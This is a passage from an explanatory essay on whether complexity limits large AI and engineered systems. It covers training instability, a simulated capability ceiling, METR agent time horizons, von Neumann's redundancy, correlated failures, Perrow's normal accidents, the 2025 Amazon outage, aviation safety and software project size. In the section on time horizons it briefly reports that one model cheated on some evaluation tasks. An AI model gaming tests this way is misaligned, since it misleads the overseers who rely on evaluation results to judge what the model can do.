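| *Kimi K2* | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | No spikes |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | No spikes |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger model | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | Recurring spikes, controlled by two new methods |
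| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 375 billion | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 rollbacks |

### A cost so far, and not a barrier

Instability did not stop any of these projects, but it led to failed trials, repeated steps, some extra computing and a good deal of extra work for engineers. These problems did not increase steadily with size, since a model with a trillion parameters trained more smoothly than one with 375 billion.

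Kimi K2 has eight times as many parameters as GLM-130B but uses only a quarter as many for each token. Part of the newer models' success therefore comes from using only some of their parameters for each token. Their training runs still took more computation, which can be roughly measured by multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of tokens. By this measure, Kimi K2's run was about ten times as large as GLM-130B's, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's was about thirty times as large.

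These reports are also a biased sample, because companies write them about models they finished. A company that abandoned a huge run might never mention it, and the leading American developers publish little about how their training went. The published runs show that any size limit must be above the models in the table, but they cannot show that training will always be possible at larger sizes.

Engineers have not solved instability permanently, though, because each improvement in design can bring a new kind. Muon made training more efficient but produced runaway attention scores at Moonshot and rounding errors in Step 3.5 Flash. Mixtures of experts reduced the computation needed to run very large models, but their routers contributed to DeepSeek's spikes. Developers have had to find remedies for these problems, sometimes without knowing why they work.

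A network that trained smoothly can still be unreliable in use, for example by giving inconsistent answers or repeating itself. A language model feeds its own output back in as it writes, and it can get stuck in a loop, repeating the same phrase. More randomness in the choice of words helps it escape, but too much makes the text incoherent. In Farid's tests on older open models, larger models needed more randomness to escape the same kind of loop. By contrast, K2-Horizon's developers found that extensive training on long tasks made their small models prone to loops, and they added a short extra stage of training to discourage this.

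### The simulated ceiling

The most direct published case for a ceiling comes from a 2024 preprint by Susnjak and colleagues, who simulated an imaginary AI system's scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. They did not train or test any neural networks.

The simulation works as follows:

1. Each benchmark has a score between 0 and 1, which starts at a random value between 0 and 0.7.
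2. At every step, each score changes by a random amount that is positive on average. The gains get smaller as the score rises.
3. The average of all the scores stands for the system's complexity.
4. Once the average passes 0.8, the rule changes. Each score now moves up or down at random, with no tendency to improve.

Susnjak and colleagues ran the simulation with 2, 5, 10 and 20 benchmarks. In every version the scores rose steadily until the average reached 0.8 and then became erratic. They also built a detector that measures how quickly the spread of the scores is changing and raises an alarm when the rate passes a tuned threshold. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within ten steps after the scores became erratic. On new simulations the detector succeeded 62.8% of the time with 2 benchmarks, 86.4% with 5, 88.2% with 10 and 95.5% with 20.

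The instability comes entirely from the fourth rule. Without it, the same scores would keep rising to 1. In May's model and the 1988 network model, the threshold follows from how the parts affect one another, and anyone can check what happens when the links change. In this simulation, the benchmarks affect one another only through their average, which triggers the switch. The paper states that treating abilities as independent is an oversimplification, and that the value of 0.8 was "not empirically derived" but "an arbitrary marker".

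The detection rates therefore measure how well the method finds a change that the researchers introduced themselves. They are not evidence that real systems will become erratic in this way. The method could be useful if real systems ever did, and developing such a method was one of the paper's two stated aims.

One result even suggests the opposite, that a system with more parts is steadier overall in this model. The paper treats the runs with more benchmarks as larger-scale systems, and their average scores swung less after the switch. The reason is statistical, since independent random movements partly cancel. If the movements are of similar size, the average of 20 scores varies about a third as much as the average of 2.

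The paper has two better arguments that don't rely on the simulation. First, it cites research in which networks in the chaotic phase learned unstable features and performed poorly when their input changed slightly. But the chaotic phase depends on connection strengths, as the 1988 model shows, and engineers can adjust those at any size. The second argument concerns the brain's regulatory mechanisms, but normalisation and QK-Clip play a similar role in AI. Both keep a network's internal values within limits during training, and normalisation also does so when the finished model runs.

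In the journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2026, Susnjak and colleagues compare their detector with two established techniques. One adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance, and the other estimates Lyapunov exponents. The comparison shows that different methods can detect different forms of instability, from abrupt shifts to gradual increases, but it uses only simulated transitions.

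The new version also cites the "jagged capability frontier", the observation that language models do some difficult tasks well and fail at others that look easier. It argues that crossing a critical threshold could make such boundaries much sharper. But jaggedness is variation between tasks for one model at one time, whereas the simulation is about scores that swing over time, so a system could be very uneven across tasks and still be stable.

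### The prediction and later models

DeepSeek's results provide a rough check on what happens above 0.8. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the new models with their predecessor, V3.2, on 24 benchmarks, before the training that turns them into assistants. V3.2 already scored above 80% on 14 of them. On those 14, the larger V4 model scored higher on 12 and lower on two, by 0.1 and 1.7 points. The average rose from about 87% to 89%. If the changes had been random, about as many scores would have fallen as risen.

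Across all 24 benchmarks, though, V3.2 averaged 72% and the larger V4 model averaged 78%. Neither model reaches the threshold by this average, but both pass it when only the 14 benchmarks are counted. Whether a network passes therefore depends on which tests someone includes. Adding a hard test lowers the network's supposed complexity without changing the network, so an average benchmark score cannot be the quantity that makes a machine unstable.

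The comparison also counts against the first premise, if complexity means the number of parts. The smaller V4 model has 284 billion parameters to V3.2's 671 billion, but it scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes this to better design, data and training.

In 2024, Susnjak and colleagues thought language models were more likely to reach a plateau than to become complex enough to cross the threshold and turn erratic. One reason was that language models use a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the problem, and so cannot reason at length as people do. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, which lets them use more computation on harder problems. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has three levels of effort, from quick answers to very long deliberation.

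Another reason was that good training text would run out, but developers now generate much of it. Computer programs, mostly language models, wrote or rewrote about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's training data. To test whether rewriting helps, Moonshot trained an early version of Kimi K2 on the same factual text in different ways. The model answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions.

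For its remaining argument, the preprint cites a finding that each equal improvement in a model's performance on a concept requires multiplying the number of examples in the training data. This is the same logarithmic pattern as in Vinge's formula for software, so it implies that further improvement takes increasing amounts of data, not that performance has a ceiling.

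## Reliable systems from unreliable parts, and the accidents that remain

A machine can be stable and still fail when one part gives a wrong result and other parts use it. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, every step has to be right, and each is right 99.9% of the time. The chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 5,000 steps, it is less than 1%.

The intuition that very large systems cannot work comes largely from this arithmetic. It assumes that each step fails independently, that nobody catches a mistake in time to repair it, and that engineers cannot make the steps more reliable.

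### How long AI agents can keep going

AI agents look especially vulnerable because they work through a task in many steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a way to measure this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs an agent on the same tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, rather than how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

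Ord (2025) reports in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate fitted the first results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life, h. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

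High reliability is very expensive under this rule. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, it gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, for which the rule would predict only 6%.

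Ord has since stopped claiming that agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite, a failure rate that accelerates. Zhao proves that curves as shallow as METR's cannot show which is right, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

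For example, suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent completes 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate within each task is constant, but the agent seems hardly ever to fail in the second hour because almost all its successes at either length are on easy tasks.

Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally easy when it is part of a longer task. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions of the task shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in which the models had to look up information. Multiplying a fixed success rate per step may therefore overestimate how often a single agent with a lot to keep track of will complete a long task.

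The success rate also changes over the years. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in a news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in early 2025. If the half-life rule held exactly and the two sets of tasks were comparable, agents would now be about one-fortieth as likely to fail in any given minute of human work.

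These figures are rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

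Agents are less reliable in everyday work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can usually be marked by a computer. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that take two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them without further help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's data put the 80% horizon 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal data do. For its update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

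### Von Neumann's answer

John von Neumann studied the problem of unreliable parts in the early 1950s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes that kept burning out. His 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* showed how redundancy could keep errors from building up.

In the simplest version, three copies of a part do the same calculation and the machine takes the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³, so its total error rate is 3p² − 2p³. An error rate of 1% becomes about 0.03%. An error rate of 0.1% becomes about 0.0003%, and the job with 1,000 steps succeeds 99.7% of the time instead of 37%, for three times the work.

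But the device that counts the votes is also a part, and it can fail. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε (epsilon), the error rate after a vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The error rate after a vote can never fall below ε, the rate at which the counter fails, but voting stops errors from accumulating. If a signal passes through 100 parts in a row and each part flips it 1% of the time, it comes out wrong 43% of the time. With a three-way vote at every stage, and counters that fail 1% of the time, the error rate stays at about 1% however many stages there are.

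Voting works only if ε, the error rate of each part, is below one in six. If ε is 10%, repeated votes hold the output's error rate at about 15%. Above one in six, each round of voting adds more errors than it removes, and the output's error rate drifts towards 50%. This is a hard limit on the noise in each part, but below it a machine can have as many stages as its builders can pay for.

Building a reliable machine from unreliable parts may require many more parts. Supplying every vote with three separate copies would triple the machinery at each stage, so von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and shuffled the wires between votes. The parts in this design had to fail less than about 1% of the time. When they failed once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires still gave the wrong result 2.7% of the time, while a bundle of 10,000 did so less than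 once in a billion operations. Using ten times as many parts thus made errors more than a hundred million times rarer, but the design needed thousands of wires in place of one to begin with.

Later engineers rarely needed so much extra hardware, because transistors are far more reliable than vacuum tubes and some forms of redundancy use less hardware than copying. A common kind of computer memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the machine locate and correct any single wrong bit.

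### A million steps without an error

Von Neumann's method also works on language models, at least for one puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, the leading models of 2025 usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

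Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because those were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

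If each answer is right with probability p, and the only rival is a single wrong answer, the right one gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small and cheap and made an error roughly once in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it would have had practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which gives about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of three cuts the error rate to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

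The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same error rate, a task a thousand times longer, with a billion steps, would need a lead of four, raising the cost per step by about a third. This slow growth depends on very small steps, because two agents that make occasional mistakes are unlikely to produce the same long sequence. By the paper's formula, at an error rate of one in 1,000, giving each agent 10,000 moves at a time would multiply the cost by about 22,000.

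The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out, which a few lines of ordinary code could also have done. Each agent needed to know very little about earlier steps, and the system could compare answers by checking whether they were identical. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

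Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether some important problems cannot be divided this way. They report promising early results with agents that decided for themselves how to split up the multiplication of large numbers. The experiment is good evidence that a high error rate per step does not make long tasks impossible, but much weaker evidence that voting can make an agent reliable at research or management.

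### Copies that fail together

All these calculations assume that copies fail independently. Suppose a part is wrong 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects every copy at once. A three-way vote then fails about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%. A vote among a thousand copies still fails 0.1% of the time, because adding copies doesn't prevent failures from the shared cause.

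Hardware failures caused by wear are fairly close to independent, since two pumps seldom break in the same minute. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that failures caused by software design mistakes are not necessarily independent. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers when it first flew in 1996. A number too large for the software disabled the backup and, a fraction of a second later, the main computer, and the rocket broke up.

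Since the late 1970s, some engineers have tried to avoid this by having separate teams each write a program to the same specification, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked without consulting one another. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on the same million inputs.

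The versions were very good individually. Six never failed, and on average a version failed about 700 times in a million. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the causes in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same inputs, apparently because those cases were hard for everybody.

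Voting still helped. The published counts imply that a vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 37 times in a million, 19 times less often than the average single version. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once in a million. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment tested versions of only one program, written by students, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but it showed that engineers can't assume versions will fail independently.

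Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently when the system must be reliable enough for life-critical use. Aviation rules, for example, require that a failure that would destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing one computer for that long would take about 114,000 years.

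The main practical objection to N-version programming was that N versions cost about N times as much as one. AI now writes code so cheaply that people have begun experimenting with the method again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. But language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing independently among three equally tempting wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The correlation was stronger between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and also between more accurate models, so better models are not necessarily more independent.

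Repeated runs of one model are often even more alike. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An analysis that Zhao cites found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Voting can improve results on the mixed third but not on tasks that the model always fails, which need a better model or a different kind of check.

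The same problem occurred on a small scale in the million-step experiment. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long and badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

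### Normal accidents

Redundancy also adds parts, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that these can cause accidents of their own. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where about half of one reactor's core melted in March 1979. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators had stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

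Perrow thought that such accidents come from a combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department can be fixed a week later. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because the system's structure makes them inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare.

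Safety devices can cause accidents, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers added metal plates late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow also did not believe that one organisation could handle both tight coupling and interactive complexity well. In his view, tight coupling requires central control and instant obedience, because there is no time for discussion, but in an interactively complex system people on the spot must use their own judgement, because no rulebook covers every combination of faults.

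Complex systems can work even if they sometimes have accidents. The plants Perrow was writing about had run for years, and he wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their worst accidents would be intolerable. If he is right, the builders of AI will sometimes lose control of systems that normally work, but that isn't evidence of a hard limit on how intelligent a machine they can build.

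### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Large computing services have both of Perrow's properties, and their owners often publish detailed accounts of their failures. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world, including Snapchat, Signal and several British banks. The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on.

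To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. DynamoDB runs on a huge, changing collection of machines, so software keeps the directory up to date. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which addresses to use, and programs called Enactors put them into effect. Amazon ran three Enactors in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed. According to Amazon's account, the failure developed as follows:

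1. One Enactor ran unusually slowly. Before it started, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced newer plans. A second Enactor applied the latest one and began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many versions old.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
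4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, although it was now in use. DynamoDB's main entry had no addresses left, and the muddle prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs could no longer find the database.
5. Engineers restored the entry by hand at 2:25 am. By then, the system that rents out virtual servers had lost track of many of its physical machines, because it depended on DynamoDB to keep in touch with them. It tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once. There were so many that requests expired before they finished and went back into the queue.
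6. No procedure existed for this situation. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 am it had recovered contact.
7. New servers then started up faster than the network could connect them. Automatic health checks judged them faulty and took them out of service, then put them back, over and over, and an automatic safeguard removed working capacity as well. Engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 am. Amazon's virtual servers were fully back to normal at 1:50 pm, 14 hours after the start.

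Much of this fits Perrow's theory. The race required at least two Enactors, so the redundancy was part of the cause. The health checks, another safety device, prolonged the trouble. Repairing the original fault took less than three hours, but that fault had already set off others, which continued after the repair.

Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is harder to defend. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake, a race condition, for decades. The slow Enactor could have repeated its check just before it made the change, and the clean-up could have skipped any plan still in use. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide until it had added protection. Perrow could answer that the next accident will involve some other combination, and that there are too many combinations to check. For a few hours Amazon's engineers could not make the system do what they wanted, a mild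 loss of control, but they had it working again the same day without making it smaller.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They spent long periods with American air traffic controllers, on aircraft carriers and at a nuclear power station.

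Carrier crews appeared to have found a way around Perrow's dilemma. In routine work they followed a strict hierarchy, but when something went wrong, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. They trained constantly, several people watched each important operation, and officers rewarded sailors for reporting their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found. The next day, the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony.

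The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group. But Sagan found a long series of near misses, some of which began with safety devices. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and signalled fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

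Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, and that organisations have strong motives to hide near misses instead of learning from them. A clean record may therefore be partly due to luck, especially when a system has operated for only a few decades and the accident is very rare.

Perrow's critics also have a strong case. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that Three Mile Island had a precedent. In 1977, at a similar reactor in Ohio, a relief valve had also stuck open, and operators had cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason. Engineers at the company that built both reactors asked for new instructions, but these did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time. On this reading, the accident was foreseeable and resulted from a failure to pass on a warning. Hopkins also complained that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough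 to be measured. The theory gives no accident rate, so even a very good safety record cannot refute it.

Nancy Leveson, of the 27-version experiment, and several colleagues later criticised both sides. They argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because he thought of safety engineering mainly as adding redundancy, when engineers can also remove hazards or simplify the design. They also argued that the Berkeley group's approach confuses reliability with safety. A system can cause a disaster even when every part works exactly as specified, if the specification is wrong.

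### The record of airliners

Commercial aviation is a good test because Perrow classed aircraft as both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and because there are enough flights to measure even a very low risk. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding. It was one in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977, one in 7.9 million from 2008 to 2017, and one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. At the most recent rate, someone who took one random flight a day would survive for 37,000 years on average.

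The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. Death tolls vary a lot from year to year because fatal accidents are so rare. In 2025 two disasters alone, an Air India crash in Ahmedabad and a collision over Washington, killed more than 300 people.

Over the same half-century, airliners gained far more software and the skies became much busier. Flying did not become more dangerous as it grew more complex, because people kept finding and removing causes of accidents. Investigators publish what they learn from each crash. Since 1976, pilots and controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA. Crews practise rare emergencies in simulators, and instruments warn them about high ground and other aircraft.

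The industry also learned to look for shared causes of failure. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet leaving Miami began losing oil from all three engines because mechanics had fitted parts without their rubber seals to each. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. Rules for twin-engined planes on long ocean routes now generally bar a mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

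Additions to a system still cause new accidents. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down automatically, to make the plane handle more like earlier models. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. This is the kind of failure that Leveson and colleagues describe, because the software did what its specification required. Regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. The revised software compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree.

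Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018 to 2022 includes both crashes, so even a serious design failure did not reverse the trend. But the airline industry took decades of accidents to become this safe, and it flies similar aircraft millions of times a year and changes their design slowly. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so they have much less time to learn how each one fails.

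## What large software projects show about size

Large programs are a good test of whether complexity limits what engineers can build. Code has no weight, does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy, so the main limit on a program's size is people's ability to make its parts work together. Researchers have also been measuring software for half a century. They can roughly estimate a program's description length by counting its lines, and they can examine the code to see how its parts are coupled.

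### Why effort grows faster than size

In the 1960s, Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its new mainframe computers. The project was late and far over budget, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) Brooks explained why adding people to a late project tends to make it later. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 links between people. A team of 10 has 45 links and a team of 100 has 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

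Suppose every pair of people on a team spends half an hour a week coordinating. In a team of ten, each person then spends 4.5 hours of a 40-hour week coordinating, which leaves the team 355 hours for other work. A team of 40 has 820 hours left. In a team of 80, each person spends 39.5 hours coordinating, and the team has 40 hours left.

This would be a hard limit on the size of a team only if everyone had to deal with everyone else. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and one member of each team deals with the other teams, they have 495 links instead of 4,950. The work then has to divide the same way, into pieces that ten people can mostly handle by themselves.

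In practice, effort grows much more slowly than the number of links. Barry Boehm's COCOMO model, fitted to 63 projects and published in 1981, makes effort proportional to program size raised to a power between 1.05 and 1.20, depending on the kind of project. Under this model, a program ten times as long takes 11 to 16 times the effort, so each line takes 12% to 58% more effort.

Large projects also last longer, which gives customers more time to change their minds. The software consultant Capers Jones (2004) found that the requirements for very large systems grow by 1 to 3% a month during analysis and design. At 2% a month, they grow by about a fifth over ten months.

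In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential complexity belongs to the problem, so a payroll program must handle all the tax rules however well programmers write it. Accidental complexity comes from the tools and from earlier decisions, such as an awkward programming language. Better tools help mainly with accidental complexity. If it takes up half of all effort, removing all of it only doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires it to take up at least nine-tenths. Brooks therefore predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

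This partly answers Lanier's question about whether the difficulty of software is intrinsic. Some of it is, since essential complexity sets a minimum amount of work for a particular program, but it doesn't limit how large programs can be.

### The case for a limit

In 1968 IBM asked Meir Lehman, an engineer it had hired to build computers, to study how its programmers worked. They were writing more lines a day and passing more tests, but Lehman thought that productivity over the product's life had probably fallen, because the programmers were losing sight of the system as a whole (Godfrey and German, 2013, *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws*).

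Lehman and a colleague, Laszlo Belady, later studied successive releases of OS/360. Brooks summarised their results: the number of modules grew steadily from release to release, but the number affected by each release grew exponentially. Programmers call any separate unit of code a module, even if it is tightly coupled to the rest. If that growth continued, every change would eventually affect every module. Brooks expected repairs to such a system to introduce new faults as fast as they removed old ones, until the system had to be redesigned.

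Lehman's law of increasing complexity generalises this. It holds that a program in everyday use becomes more complex and harder to change as people modify it, unless they also work to reduce the complexity. Israeli and Feitelson point out in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that the law is hard to test, because rising complexity fits it and falling complexity can be explained by work to reduce it.

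The computer scientist Władysław Turski proposed a version that is easier to test. In his formula, each release adds an amount of code equal to a constant divided by the square of the program's current size, because programmers have to consider every possible interaction between the parts. Size therefore grows with the cube root of the number of releases. A program that has 1,000 modules at its 10th release reaches 2,000 at about its 80th and 4,000 at about its 640th. The effort needed for further growth rises very steeply but, as with Vinge's logarithm, size has no upper limit.

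### Projects that fail

More direct evidence for a limit comes from abandoned projects. Jones measures their size in function points, which count a program's inputs, outputs, queries, files and connections to other systems instead of its lines of code. Ten thousand function points correspond to about 1.25 million statements in C.

Jones (2000), in *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers*, repeats these figures from a book published in 1995:

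| Size in function points | Early or on time | Delayed | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 21% | 65% |

Jones has published much lower rates elsewhere. *Software PM and PM software* (1999) reports that "over 20 percent" of systems with 10,000 function points or more fail or are cancelled. *ROI in Software PM Tools & Software QC* (undated) gives a failure or cancellation rate of up to 30%. *Early Sizing and Early Risk Analysis for Software Projects* (2012 or later) reports that about 35% of systems above 10,000 function points are never completed.

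The 2004 article describes about 250 projects of at least that size. About 25 met their targets for cost, schedule and quality, and about 50 overran by less than 35%. The other 175, or 70% of the sample, had major delays or overruns, or ended without a finished product. This group includes systems that worked but were very late, so 70% is not a cancellation rate.

None of these figures comes from a random sample. Jones collected data from clients who had commissioned studies of their projects and from lawsuits in which Jones was an expert witness. Jones concedes that people mostly call software consultants, like doctors, when something is wrong. Data on very large projects is also scarce. Software Measurement Services lists 1,122 projects from an international benchmark collection, and only eight are larger than 9,000 function points. Kelly reports in *More facts and figures from Capers Jones*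 that Jones admits less than 1% of the necessary data is available.

The pattern in the table is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Cancellations become more common with every tenfold increase in size, but some projects succeed at every size. Some working systems are also well above the size in the bottom row, such as Windows 7, which Jones estimates at about 202,000 function points.

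Jones blames poor management as well as size. Large systems usually run late because they contain so many defects that testing continues for months, and the successful projects in the 2004 sample had better planning, estimates and quality control. Jones (1999) claims that spending about $110 per function point on management tools and inspections could raise the chance of success from under 30% to over 75%. Jones's employer sold such tools, so that estimate needs independent support.

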